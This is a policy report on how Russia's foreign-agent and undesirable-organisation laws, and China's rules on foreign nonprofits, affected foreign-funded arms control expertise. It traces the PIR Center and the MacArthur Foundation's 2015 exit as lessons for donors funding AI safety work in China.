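# Russian and Chinese restrictions on foreign-funded expert communities, and what they mean for funding AI safety work in China

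## Foreign-funded security experts and the ways a government can restrict them

From the early 1990s, private American foundations paid for much of the independent research on nuclear arms control in Russia and some of it in China. Both governments have since restricted this kind of funding. In July 2012 Russia created the status of "foreign agent" for nonprofits that take foreign funds and deal with political issues, and a law of May 2015 allowed it to ban foreign organisations as "undesirable", as Euromaidan Press' *How Russia uses think-tanks to promote its foreign policy agenda* recounts. In 2017 China began requiring foreign nonprofits, which its law calls overseas NGOs, to register with the police. Russia and China are the host states here, meaning the countries where the foreign-funded experts work and whose laws apply to them.

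It is hard to say how much these laws damaged security expertise, because some donors were leaving for their own reasons and relations with the United States were worsening at the same time. The answer now matters to donors who want to fund AI safety work in China, meaning technical and policy research to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

### What arms control experts do

An expert community is the set of researchers, institutes, journals and training programmes that produce knowledge on one policy subject in one country. In arms control, for instance, its researchers work out whether a state could hide warheads from inspectors, or how a rival would respond to a new missile defence. Ministries and weapons laboratories also employ such specialists, but a community outside government lets them read one another's work, disagree in print and train successors without going through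 a chain of command.

The PIR Center in Moscow had the usual parts of an expert community, including a journal, a textbook and a school. Vladimir Orlov, a journalist who had covered the talks over Soviet warheads left in Ukraine, had the idea for the journal, *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control"), in 1994, and the center grew up around it. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019), Russia's specialists at the time worked in technical institutes and state bodies and had few public venues. Orlov's Kremlin contacts passed copies of the journal to senior policymakers, and a foreign ministry official once called to complain about an article on missile technology. The center later published a 500-page textbook, the first academic book on nonproliferation in Russian, and from 2001 it ran a yearly school, taught in Russian,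 for young diplomats, scientists and officers. A junior Kyrgyz diplomat who attended in 2008 became ambassador in Vienna nine years later, with the International Atomic Energy Agency in his portfolio. This account comes from the center's own funder, so its praise should be discounted, but anyone can check the textbook and the school.

Experts also talk to their counterparts abroad. In Track 2 dialogue, no participant represents a government. Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* describes a Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue between the US and China, which two American institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Think-tank experts, retired officials and serving officers from both countries took part.

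Such talks can matter a good deal. Around the end of the 1960s, scientists worried that defences against ballistic missiles would set off a race between offence and defence, and proposed a treaty to limit them. According to a 1989 account by the physicist Frank von Hippel, two senior Soviet scientists helped persuade their government, and so contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Talks like these need people on both sides who understand the technical argument and whose own officials will listen to them. If a government silences or discredits its experts, both it and other countries lose this way of reaching agreement.

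### Why the money came from abroad

The Soviet Union had no nongovernmental research organisations. At the end of the 1980s, about 97 percent of the support for science came from the federal budget, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). When that budget collapsed, researchers had few other sources of funding. Federal spending on civilian science fell roughly fivefold during the 1990s, and by 1999 the research and development workforce was about 45 percent of its 1990 size. Scientists' pay ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy.

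Policy institutes fared no better than laboratories. At IMEMO, a leading Moscow institute for international affairs, state money dropped to under 40 percent of its former level and no longer covered wages. *Time to Survive*, a history of those years, describes how managers leased out space, let small businesses set up on the premises, sent staff to foreign centres and encouraged everyone to seek grants at home and abroad. New institutes had even less to draw on. The economist Anders Aslund (2012) recalls that many impressive independent think tanks appeared in the 1990s, largely with Western financing. He names the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation of New York among the donors that followed George Soros's lead.

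Nobody has a firm figure for how much Russian research came to depend on foreign money. A former head of the Russian Foundation for Basic Research estimated that foreign sources financed about half of the country's basic science in 1995. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the statistics Dezhina and Graham report for science as a whole, in which the foreign share rose by only about 10 percent between 1992 and 1999. The two figures cover different things, and neither separates out arms control.

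The American foundations were willing to pay partly out of fear. Carnegie Corporation had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, about half of it on Soviet matters. When the Soviet Union broke up, it turned to "loose nukes", meaning weapons and materials that a weakened state might fail to guard. By 2005 it had spent roughly $120 million on projects related to the region, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Carnegie Corporation and Russia* (2005). *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010), also published by Carnegie, describes conditions in the closed cities where the Soviet Union had built its bombs. Scientists there earned as little as $50 or $100 a month and often waited months for it, and the director of a weapons design centre in one of the cities killed himself in 1996 because he could not pay his staff. Elena Sokova, a Russian-born nonproliferation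 expert cited in the same report, thought there was only a very slim chance that weapons designers would sell their knowledge, though still a chance.

The foundations also believed, with some reason, that paying for experts worked. In 1991 the US Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar legislation, which funded work to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* credits Carnegie Corporation's president with bringing Senators Nunn and Lugar together with Ashton Carter, a Harvard scholar and the principal author of a key study. It also credits more than a decade of earlier Carnegie and MacArthur grants with gradually creating the research field that people like Carter came from.

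The foundations also wanted Russia to become a democracy. The MacArthur Foundation opened an office in Moscow in 1992, and its *Our Work in Russia* gives the original aim as helping the transition to "a civil and democratic society". From 1993 it ran a competition that made more than a thousand grants to individual scholars, journalists and practitioners across the former Soviet Union, some of whom went on to start institutes. According to Pasic's *Foundations in Security*, a single Ford Foundation programme covered concern about "nuclear weapons loosely controlled by weak governments", human rights and accountable government. The same donors therefore often funded both security work and democratisation. MacArthur maintains that it never supported political activity in Russia, but an official who wanted to treat all of this funding as political could find evidence for that view.

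Much of the money never went to Russia. Carnegie Corporation of New York reported that its charter ruled out direct grants to former Soviet institutions, and it paid Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Monterey Institute to work with Russian partners. The ban cannot have been complete in practice, since Carnegie dates its first grant to the PIR Center to 2000. The MacArthur Foundation made its first grants in China in 1988. According to its *Investing in China*, one aim was to "cultivate a new community of experts" and link them to policymakers. Most of the Chinese recipients it describes were universities and research institutes within the state system, unlike Moscow's new think tanks.

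Andrew Carnegie founded two of the organizations in this history, and their names are similar. Carnegie Corporation of New York gives grants. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank with over 200 experts around the world, and it created the Carnegie Moscow Center in 1993. Carnegie Corporation has often funded the Endowment, including for the Moscow center as late as March 2022, according to the grant list in its *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. In June 2026, after the events described here, Carnegie Corporation renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Its communications chief, Celeste Ford (2026), gives confusion among the sister institutions as one reason in *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?*.

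### Five instruments of restriction

A government that wants less foreign-funded security research, or more say over it, can restrict the recipient, the donor, the information or the individual researcher.

| Instrument | What the government does | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Public label on the recipient | Lists a local organisation or person as foreign-funded, under a damaging name | The local institute or researcher, who may go on working but loses partners and standing |
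| Ban on the donor | Forbids a named foreign organisation to operate | The donor, and then anyone local who keeps working with it |
| Licence for the donor | Lets foreign nonprofits work only after registration or filing | The donor, and the local body that must vouch for it |
| Control of information | Closes sites, data or subjects to outsiders | Researchers on both sides, whether or not any money changes hands |
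| Criminal liability for the individual | Prosecutes a person over contacts, disclosures or links to a banned body | The researcher, usually a citizen of the host state |

The "foreign agent" label restricts an institute by damaging its reputation. The term was synonymous with "spy" during the Cold War (The Moscow Times, 2015), and a ministry or university that still wants to consult a labelled institute has to explain why.

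The threat of a ban can be enough to make a foreign donor leave. In July 2015 the upper house of Russia's parliament put MacArthur on a "stop-list" with twelve other foreign organisations. The prosecutor general and the foreign and justice ministries were then to decide whether each one threatened the constitutional order, defence or security, according to The Moscow Times' *MacArthur Foundation to Shut Moscow Branch, Cites Crackdown on NGOs*. MacArthur chose to close its Moscow branch before they decided. Euromaidan Press counts it among the donors whose activities the law terminated, though this happened without a formal ban.

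A licence restricts work before it begins rather than afterwards. The donor needs an official agreement or filing before it starts, so there may be no public trace of a refusal, and there is none of a project that nobody dared to propose.

Controlling information is the oldest of the five methods, and a government can do it without a law on nonprofits. Russia's security service began locking down the nuclear cities around 2000, more than a decade before the foreign-agent law. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, guards at one of these cities turned away Siegfried Hecker, the former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, after US embassy officials joined his party at short notice.

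Unlike the other restrictions, criminal liability exposes local experts to prison, a risk that a donor's lawyers in New York do not share. A foundation can close an office and move its staff, but a Russian or Chinese physicist with a family and a security clearance mostly can't leave.

### Signs that a community is hollowing out

Hollowing out means that an expert community loses people, organisations, independent research or foreign contacts, even if its institutions survive in name. Counting the institutes still open can miss this loss, because they may stay open long after their work has changed.

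Closures are the easiest sign to check. Lost funding is nearly as easy to check, because American foundations publish their grants, but one also has to find out whether domestic funds replaced them. People are harder to track. In the 1990s many Russian researchers stayed on an institute's staff list while earning their living elsewhere, and by one estimate that Dezhina and Graham cite, ten scientists left for other work inside Russia for every one who emigrated. A staff list would have missed most of this movement. By the same figures, Russian science lost more than half its people before any of the laws existed, so a later decline is weak evidence of the laws' effect unless it is compared with the earlier one.

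An institute is still independent if it publishes findings that its government would dislike. On Think Tanks, a platform that studies policy institutes, describes one group of Russian think tanks as especially exposed to the foreign-agent law. It reports that most of the think tanks in this group that had not yet been labelled foreign agents moved from objective analysis towards open loyalty to the government. If that is right, comparing labelled institutes with unlabelled ones will understate the law's effect, because the unlabelled ones changed too.

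Contacts abroad can make experts look more independent than they are. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russian think tanks promote Kremlin interests in the West* reports that dissenting researchers lose their positions, while those who remain increasingly serve as discreet channels to Western diplomats and think tanks. The service is an adversary of Russia and has its own reasons to discourage such meetings. Still, the number of meetings could hold steady or even rise while the people attending lose the freedom to say what they think, so contacts and independence need separate checks.

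### Three causes that produce the same losses

An institute may close and lose its staff and American partners because of the law, because its funder changed priorities, or because relations between the two states worsened until neither side wanted the work.

The Ford Foundation left Russia for its own reasons. It announced in April 2009 that it would close its offices in Moscow and Hanoi after losing almost a third of its assets in a year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation to Close Offices In Hanoi and Moscow* (2009) reported. Philanthropy News Digest's *Ford Foundation to Close Offices in Russia, Vietnam* reported that this would save about $4 million. Russia's foreign-agent law came three years later and would not explain the closure in Hanoi. The MacArthur Foundation's case is less clear. It left Russia in 2015, citing the crackdown on nonprofits, but in 2021 it decided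 to stop funding nuclear arms control altogether. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, lamented that decision on behalf of an American grantee. Had MacArthur stayed in Moscow, its nuclear grantees there would probably have lost their funding some years later anyway.

Political disputes between states can disrupt foreign-funded work even without a law on nonprofits, as happened with the Nuclear Cities Initiative, a US government programme to move Russian weapons scientists into civilian business. Carnegie Corporation of New York funded a private council that supported the programme. The programme essentially ended in 2003 in a dispute over who would be liable for American work in Russia, but Carnegie lists many other problems: rising oil prices, which meant Moscow no longer needed the money; new restrictions from the security service; the dispute over Iraq; and a Congress that saw few jobs for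 its money. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the Russian government increasingly regarded foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of past dependence. Bad relations can also directly discourage unofficial talks. Von Hippel observed that when Cold War tensions were at their worst, people in government did not always welcome contacts between scientists.

These causes reinforce one another, since hostility between states encourages restrictive laws, and a restrictive law gives a foundation's board a reason to spend elsewhere. Timing, the funder's actions in other countries and the kinds of work that survived can help to separate them. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for Policy Studies in Russia* lists a grant to the PIR Center for US-Russian nuclear dialogue in December 2018, six years after the foreign-agent law. The law therefore did not cut off all foreign money for arms control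 at once.

AI safety work in China resembles arms control in some respects. The technology has military uses, and there are few specialists. American exchanges with China on security and politics have also deteriorated since 2020, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's description of a grant it made in March 2026. The comparison is weaker in other respects. China is far richer than Russia was in 1995, and Chinese law screens foreign donors before they begin, while Russia's laws restricted donors and recipients who had already been working for twenty years. The Russian and Chinese arms control cases are useful to the extent that they help show whether foreign funders of AI safety work in China, and the Chinese researchers who would take their money, face the same risk.

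## Russia's foreign-agent law and the PIR Center

Russia's foreign-agent law put the groups it covered on a public register and gave them duties that other nonprofits did not have, but it did not forbid anyone to take foreign money. The PIR Center, a Moscow nonproliferation institute that had received American grants since 1995, spent almost eighteen months on the register. It then came off the register and continued to receive American grants, which is hard to explain from the text of the law alone.

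### Foreign money and "political activity"

The law counted money as foreign if it came from a foreign state, organisation or citizen, or from a Russian body that had received such money. It set no minimum, and officials did not have to show that the money had paid for anything political. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints from 73 Russian groups in *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022). In one of those cases, the foreign money was a refund from an Oslo hotel to a group that had overpaid for conference rooms.

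To count as a foreign agent, a group also had to engage in political activity, which the 2012 law defined as taking part in, or paying for, political actions meant to influence state decisions and public opinion. The law exempted science, culture, health care, the protection of plants and animals, and several other fields. On paper, this should have protected a research institute. In April 2014 Russia's Constitutional Court held that work in an exempt field stayed exempt even when it aimed to influence state policy, as long as that aim was limited to that field.

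Officials paid little attention to the exemptions. The Human Rights Resource Centre, a legal support group in St Petersburg, collected seventy grounds that officials had used to class something as political, including scientific research, giving books to a library and holding a teleconference between Moscow and Tbilisi. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that Russian practice had made the exemptions meaningless.

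Arms control research was always hard to classify under the law. A paper on how far Russia could safely cut its arsenal is research, but its author presumably also hopes that someone in the defence ministry will act on it. An amendment of June 2016 made this problem worse for arms control institutes. It named national security, defence and foreign policy among the fields of political activity, and it counted public discussions and published opinions on state policy as forms of that activity. The law still exempted science, so an official could class the same paper as either science or political activity.

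### What a listed group had to do

A listed group had to mark everything it published as the work of a foreign agent. It had to keep separate accounts for foreign money and submit to an audit every year. It also had to report on its activities and managers every six months and on its spending every three months, while other Russian nonprofits reported annually. The Justice Ministry inspected it at least once a year and could come unannounced if someone complained.

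A group that failed to register, or left the label off a publication, faced a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 roubles (about €7,500 to €12,500 at the time). "Malicious" avoidance of registration was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which an amendment of December 2020 raised to five. Other laws barred listed groups from election work and from nominating prison monitors, and from July 2016 excluded them from a category of nonprofits with priority for state funding. The funding exclusion might well matter more to an arms control institute than the ban on election work.

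At first groups had to register themselves, and almost none did. Human Rights Watch's *Government Against Rights Groups* (2016) names only one that volunteered in the law's first two years. From March 2013 officials inspected hundreds of groups, ordered some to register and took others to court. The PIR Center received such an order and did not register either.

Russia's human rights ombudsman, Vladimir Lukin, challenged the law on behalf of four organisations. The Constitutional Court upheld it on 8 April 2014, ruling that the size, form and duration of foreign funding made no difference and that the term "foreign agent" was not meant to discredit anyone. It objected only to the minimum fines, because judges could not adjust them to a group's means. Parliament then responded to the boycott by letting the ministry list groups without their consent. The amendment took effect on 4 June 2014,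 and the ministry listed five groups the next day. By July 2015 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had found at least 189 court cases under the law, of which the groups had won 28 and lost 121.

### The government's defence and the American law

The government defended the law as a transparency measure. It argued that Russians were entitled to know who paid for political advocacy, and that listed groups could still speak freely and accept money from anyone. According to Amnesty International's *Agents of the People*, officials repeatedly called the listing a "mere formality". In a statement circulated by the OSCE (2016), the European security organisation, Russian diplomats argued that the term "foreign agent" fit Memorial, a well-known human rights and historical society. It had received about 171 million roubles from abroad in under two years, and foreign sources had supplied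 93.3 percent of its earmarked funding in 2014 and all of it in 2015.

The European Court accepted that openness about funding was a legitimate aim, and the groups that had sued agreed. But a government can achieve this with less burdensome rules. Israel, for example, requires groups that get more than half their money from foreign state bodies to disclose it on an online form. In the PIR Center's case, the public learned very little from the label, since both of the center's main American donors publish their grants.

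Russian officials also argued that they had copied the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. The comparison is partly fair, because FARA defines "political activities" about as broadly as the Russian law does, covering anything meant to influence officials or any section of the public on policy.

The two laws differ in what makes someone an agent. Under FARA, a person has to act at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal or of someone whom a foreign principal largely controls or finances. The Russian law presumed that relationship from foreign funding. A group could not rebut the presumption by showing that it chose its own projects, and officials had not established in any of the cases before the European Court that a group acted for its donor. A Washington institute that took a Russian foundation's grant for a summer school and wrote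 the syllabus itself would probably not have to register under FARA, but a Moscow institute that did the same with an American foundation's grant could end up on the Russian register.

The term "foreign agent" itself also did harm. In a large Russian survey in December 2016, 60 percent of respondents associated it with something negative and 3 percent with something positive. The government told the European Court that this was a Soviet-era stereotype, but gave no evidence. It had earlier objected so strongly to the word "agent" that the court stopped using it as the title of Russia's own representative. In June 2022 the court ruled that the law violated freedom of association. The ruling came nine years after the first complaint, according to the International Bar Association's *European Court of Human Rights rules ‘too late’ on foreign agents law*, and by then Russia had extended the law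 to media outlets and individuals. A replacement law in 2022 dropped the requirement of foreign funding and made "foreign influence" sufficient.

### The PIR Center's grants and its time on the register

The ministry listed the PIR Center on 3 September 2014, three months after gaining the power to do so on its own. The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Adds Nuclear Research Center to 'Foreign Agents' List* reported that the ministry had found both foreign funding and political activity. The nature of the political activity is less clear. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, gives only foreign funding as the reason for the listing.

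The PIR Center had received plenty of foreign funding. The MacArthur Foundation made it eight grants between 1995 and 2012, worth a total of $3,364,216. The three in the 1990s were small and mostly supported the journal *Yaderny Kontrol*. From 2001 each grant was worth $600,000 or more, or about $300,000 a year by 2010. The 2012 grant paid for salaries, office space, research and courses, so losing it would have hurt the whole institute. Carnegie Corporation lists the dates of its grants but not the amounts.

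| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | Carnegie Corporation grant for research and training, 30 months |
| July 2012 | Foreign-agent law |
| 2012 | MacArthur's last grant to the center, $600,000 over two years |
| 3 September 2014 | Justice Ministry lists the center |
| 4 December 2014 | Carnegie Corporation grant for the same work as in 2012, 24 months, described as final |
| 8 March 2015 | New procedure for leaving the register |
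| 24 February 2016 | Ministry removes the center from the register |
| 2 June 2016 | Definition of political activity extended to security and foreign policy |
| 8 December 2016 | Carnegie Corporation grant for a US-Russian working group, 24 months |
| 6 December 2018 | Carnegie Corporation grant for US-Russian dialogue, 24 months |

MacArthur's funding stopped at about the time of the foreign-agent listing. Its last grant was due to end in 2014 and the foundation left Russia in 2015, so it is unclear from the dates whether the listing or the departure ended the relationship.

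Carnegie Corporation of New York kept funding the center after it was listed as a foreign agent, making one grant three months after the listing. The word "final" in that grant's title seems to refer to the end of a particular project or type of support rather than to the foreign-agent label, since Carnegie Corporation had also called its April 2004 grant final and was funding the center again by June 2006. From 2006 each new grant began at about the time the previous one was due to end, and the last ran to December 2020. On paper, then, the label caused no gap in Carnegie Corporation's support.

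### How the center could take foreign money again

To leave the register, a group had to pass an inspection showing that it had neither received foreign money nor engaged in political activity in the year before its request. Human Rights Watch reports that the ministry removed groups because they had stopped accepting foreign funding.

This is hard to reconcile with the grant dates. If the ministry held the center to the full year, the year must have begun by February 2015, but a two-year Carnegie Corporation grant had started only the previous December. Perhaps Carnegie Corporation paid the whole grant before the year began, or the center delayed taking the money. The ministry may also have been flexible. It listed Liberal Mission, a Moscow research foundation, in May 2015 and removed it less than four months later, in September. It was much stricter with Sakhalin Environment Watch, a conservation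 group in the far east. That group gave up foreign funding as soon as it was on the register, but officials refused to remove it unless it returned all the foreign money it had ever received.

A different legal body may also have received the grant. The register covers legal entities, and a single institute can have several. The entity on the register was called the Scientific Center of International Studies "PIR". The American foundations name their grantee as the Center for Policy Studies in Russia, the institute's general English name. A body in Geneva was called the Centre russe d'études politiques, which means almost the same thing in French. *Cybersecurity and Global Internet Governance Discussed by International Experts in Geneva* (Demidov, 2012) described this body as the PIR Center's European branch. Three years later, when the Moscow entity was on the register, *Issue of global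 cyber policy discussed by Russian and international experts* (Kulikova, 2015) called the Geneva body the center's partner. Both authors worked for the PIR Center.

If the later grants went to Geneva, the Moscow entity could truthfully have reported no foreign income from Carnegie Corporation. This is only a guess, since neither article mentions grants and Carnegie Corporation's list does not identify the entity that received the money. A second entity would have offered little protection anyway. Officials treated payments from one listed Russian group to another as foreign funding, and they linked the election monitor Golos to foreign money because its directors sat on the boards of other listed groups.

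Once off the register, the center could lawfully take foreign money again, but it risked a second listing, as happened to the Movement For Human Rights, which the ministry removed in 2015 and relisted in 2019. The PIR Center seemed just as exposed. The December 2016 grant paid for a Track 1.5 working group on nuclear stability, whose recommendations the center was to publish. Six months earlier, the new definition of political activity had added security policy. If the grant went to the Moscow entity, the center had both foreign funding and political activity, so the law, read literally, covered it. OVD-Info nevertheless records no second listing.

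The most likely explanation is that officials found the work useful, or at least harmless. The foreign ministry could send its own people to the Track 1.5 talks, so it had a direct interest in them. Albert Zulkharneev, who became the center's director in 2015, told Carnegie Corporation of New York in 2019 that if the center's work was in demand, "there is no point in pressuring us". If so, the center depended on official goodwill, which its lawyers and donors could do little to secure.

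### From American grants to a state programme

Foreign institutions continued to work with the center after it was labeled a foreign agent. In June 2015, while it was on the register, it held a cybersecurity discussion in Geneva with the UN's disarmament research institute and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, attended by about fifty diplomats and experts. In 2016 it began a dual master's degree in nonproliferation with MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, and the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. Russian and American students spent one year at each school. The center's summer school held its nineteenth session in April 2019. The next month, young Russians and Americans met diplomats and senior experts in New York for one of the center's dialogues on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

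In 2019 the center still had its teaching, its foreign contacts and an American funder. It is harder to judge whether it was as free as before. Carnegie Corporation's long profile of the center that year does not mention that the ministry had listed it. In the profile, Orlov, the founder, said the goal was still to remain independent, but he also said the times called for "an understanding of realpolitik".

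The center's standing with the state changed much more than its programmes did. In 2020 it joined an official register of "socially oriented" nonprofits, which the economy ministry had drawn up on President Putin's behalf. The Russia Program's *Outsourcing Social Policy, Controlling Civil Society* explains that Putin's government has long divided nonprofits into those that deserve support because they address social problems and those that lobby for Western donors. The PIR Center had been in both groups within six years. Carnegie Corporation lists no grant to it after the one that ended that December.

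The PIR Center remains active, and its *Active Projects 2025-2026* (2025) includes research on arms control, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the BRICS countries and uranium in the Sahel, as well as the school and the dual degree. The dual degree may survive mainly in name. When students and graduates met Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov in October 2025, those from the dual degree were graduates, while the current students came from a newer master's programme that the center runs with MGIMO alone. That programme's 2025 intake had 25 students from Russia and other countries, including China, Japan and Slovakia.

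Russian state institutions now support at least part of this work. According to PIR Center's *Information Bulletin* (2026), the center and MGIMO produce their *Security Index* yearbook under Priority-2030, a state programme for universities. The latest volume has 29 chapters, and its contributors include Ryabkov and the foreign minister of Belarus. MacArthur once paid for a journal with the same name. In November 2025 the People's Front, a pro-Kremlin movement, named the center the best Russian nonprofit for its contribution to international relations. Orlov used the occasion to complain that government bodies and companies were too cautious about backing nonprofits, so domestic money may be hard to get even for an institute in favour.

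The center's account of its purpose has changed too. An undated older description, carried by EDGE Funders, lists promoting "the principles of democracy and rule of law in Russia" as one objective. The PIR Center's current description includes the phrase "defending Russia's national interests at the international level". A Croatian reader, quoted in the bulletin praising the yearbook, remarked that its analyses were clearly shaped by Russia's strategic worldview. The center still lets students argue. At a September 2025 debate on whether the threat of nuclear use was real, the teams learned their sides only a few hours beforehand. That is good training, but it is weak evidence that a staff member could publish a paper the foreign ministry disliked.

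The center has lost its American donors and probably some of its independence, but it has kept many of its people and much of its teaching. Vadim Kozyulin, who started its work on military AI, and Elena Chernenko, a journalist who attended the school in 2012 and later taught there, both wrote for the yearbook. The foreign-agent law is unlikely to have been the main cause of the losses, because the center's American programmes grew in the three years after it left the register. Relations between Russia and the United States collapsed later, with the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By then the center had seen under the law how risky it was to depend on foreign money, which may have made the turn towards the state more attractive.

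### Groups that fared worse

Few groups on the foreign-agent register were as well connected as the PIR Center. Human Rights Watch counted the register's listings in August 2016 and again in March 2017 (*Russia: Government vs. Rights Groups*, 2017).

| | 16 August 2016 | 17 March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups the ministry had listed | 138 | 158 |
| Groups that had closed | at least 22 | about 30 |
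| Groups the ministry had removed | 12 | more than 20 |
| Groups still on the active list | 105 | 100 |

The ministry added twenty groups in those seven months, but the active list got shorter because others closed or gave up foreign money. Closure was the more common way off the list. The PIR Center was one of the twelve groups that had left the list without closing by August 2016.

The PIR Center also seems to have been the only arms control institute among the 158 listed groups. The most similar were environmental groups that worked on nuclear safety, such as Bellona-Murmansk, which the ministry listed in March 2015 and which had closed by October. Most of the rest worked on human rights, the environment, health or elections. Judged by listings alone, the law barely affected security research.

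However, the register leaves out groups that changed how they operated to stay off it. The Moscow Helsinki Group, one of Russia's oldest human rights organisations, was never listed because it gave up foreign funding, but it then had to cut staff and cancel its yearly training courses. Nobody has counted the security institutes that turned down American grants to avoid the label.

Russian private money was not a safe substitute. Dmitry Zimin, a Russian businessman, founded the Dynasty Foundation in 2002 to support basic science and education. It paid for grants, conferences and summer schools. It was the country's first private funder of science and its largest private funder of physics, according to Physics Today's *Private Russian science foundation to be dissolved* (2015). The ministry listed it as a foreign agent on 25 May 2015, and its board decided on 5 July to close it. Three Russian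 scientists warned in a letter to *Nature* of dire consequences for research.

Dynasty and the PIR Center entered the register nine months apart, and their fates probably differed partly because they did different work. The PIR Center ran talks and courses that the foreign ministry could use. Dynasty gave money away, and a donor can stop giving if it dislikes the terms. Dynasty's closure also hurt people who had never applied for a foreign grant, because they lost a Russian source of research funding.

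An institute could try to replace American grants with money from other private donors or from the state. Amnesty International found that businesses were reluctant to support nonprofits for fear of trouble with the authorities. The state's presidential grants went increasingly to groups aligned with the government, and none of the listed groups won one in the third competition of 2016.

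## Russia's undesirable-organisation law and the MacArthur Foundation's exit in 2015

Under the foreign-agent law, an American foundation could keep sending money to Russia as long as a recipient there was willing to be labelled a foreign agent. On 23 May 2015 President Putin signed a law that lets prosecutors ban the foreign organisation itself and punish Russians who keep working with it. The MacArthur Foundation announced its exit from Russia less than two months later, before prosecutors had made any decision about it.

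### How prosecutors ban a foreign organisation

The Prosecutor General's Office, in coordination with the foreign ministry, can declare a foreign or international nongovernmental organisation "undesirable" if it considers the organisation a threat to Russia's constitutional order, defence capability or security. The Justice Ministry then adds the name to a public register. Prosecutors need no court order and do not have to show that the organisation broke any law. In June 2016 the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, objected that the law interfered with the right to an effective remedy and with freedom of association, assembly and expression. It called for amendments, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission says Russian law on undesirable activities of foreign NGOs* (2016).

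An organisation may learn little about why or when it was banned. OVD-Info's *Private research university*, an entry on the 2026 ban of Tufts University in Massachusetts, lists the reason as unknown, although prosecutors had accused Tufts of supporting Ukraine and spreading "unreliable information about Russia". In October 2026 the Justice Ministry added eleven organisations to the register, and Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry adds Russian opposition platform at PACE* (2026) reported that prosecutors had banned most of them ten days earlier without announcing it. Individual politicians can also start the process. Andrei Lugovoy, a member of parliament and former KGB officer, boasted in late 2025 that prosecutors had banned a sixth of the organisations on the list at his request.

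The law gets its force from its penalties for Russians. In 2015 a first offence of "participating" in a banned organisation's activities carried a fine of 15,000 roubles (then $261), and a repeat offence carried up to six years in prison, as The Moscow Times reported. The maximum is now four years for affiliation and six for organising a banned group's work, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Opposition Delegation at PACE as ‘Undesirable’* (2026). Participation is a broad term, and Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation* (2026) reports prosecutions for giving interviews to banned organisations, sharing their content and attending their events.

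Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, prosecutors used these powers to bring at least 152 administrative cases and open at least 25 criminal ones, and courts convicted at least 37 people. The figures come from the UN's special rapporteur on Russia and are cited by the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA. Few if any of these people are likely to have been arms control researchers, but a researcher deciding whether to answer an American colleague's invitation has to take the numbers seriously.

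For a Moscow institute, a ban on its donor is much worse than a foreign-agent label. A labelled institute can comply and keep the grant, but if prosecutors ban the donor, the only way to comply is to end the relationship. The ban also applies to all of the donor's grantees at once, however technical their work. Nothing a grantee does can prevent it, because prosecutors judge the donor.

### From the stop-list to the closed office

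MacArthur had put up with Russian regulation before. When an earlier law required every foreign nonprofit to re-register, the authorities accepted its application, according to the foundation's *Statement of Jonathan Fanton Regarding MacArthur's Registration in Russia* (2006). The Moscow staff looked for new areas to fund, vetted applicants, read grantees' reports and ran meetings. The foundation stayed in Russia after the US government's aid agency left in 2012 and through the first three years of the foreign-agent law.

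The MacArthur Foundation's leaders were already uneasy before the stop-list. A few months earlier, they had visited Lyudmila Alexeyeva, the head of the Moscow Helsinki Group, and asked what they could do for Russian civil society. She said they could do nothing because the authorities would not let them work, and advised them to spend the money in Ukraine. *MacArthur Foundation to close office in Russia over restrictive new laws* (Sorokina, 2015) reports the conversation and what followed.

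On 8 July 2015 the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, announced a "patriotic stop-list" of organisations that it wanted prosecutors to examine. Sorokina and Human Rights Watch both count twelve organisations on the list, including MacArthur. Eight were American, three Ukrainian and one Polish. The Moscow Times reported twelve besides MacArthur, which was probably one too many.

MacArthur's president, Julia Stasch, announced on 21 July that the Moscow office would close. She wrote that the foreign-agent law, the undesirable-organisation law, legislators' public statements and the senators' vote made it clear that the Russian government regarded the foundation's presence as unwelcome. She also wrote that MacArthur was independent of the US government and took no money from it. Putin's spokesman declined to comment, saying the matter was not on the Kremlin's agenda. The office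 ended all programme work in August.

The law's penalties, especially for a second offence, were a much greater risk to MacArthur's employees and grantees in Russia than to the foundation in Chicago, which could easily pay a fine of 15,000 roubles. Stasch's statement promised to protect the staff's "safety and well-being" and to minimise harm to grantees, though it did not give their safety as the reason for leaving. Leaving before a ban made that promise easier to keep, because MacArthur could still close its accounts, settle with its employees and wind up grants lawfully. After a ban, a grantee's final report to the foundation might have counted as maintaining ties with an undesirable organisation.

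What happened to two other donors on the stop-list suggests that MacArthur did not have a good chance of escaping a ban by waiting. Prosecutors banned the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, within three weeks of the list. The National Endowment for Democracy (2015) responded on 28 July that the law was meant to "intimidate and isolate Russian citizens". At the end of November, prosecutors banned the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy, even though its money is private. MacArthur's independence from Washington, which Stasch stressed, would therefore have been a weak defence.

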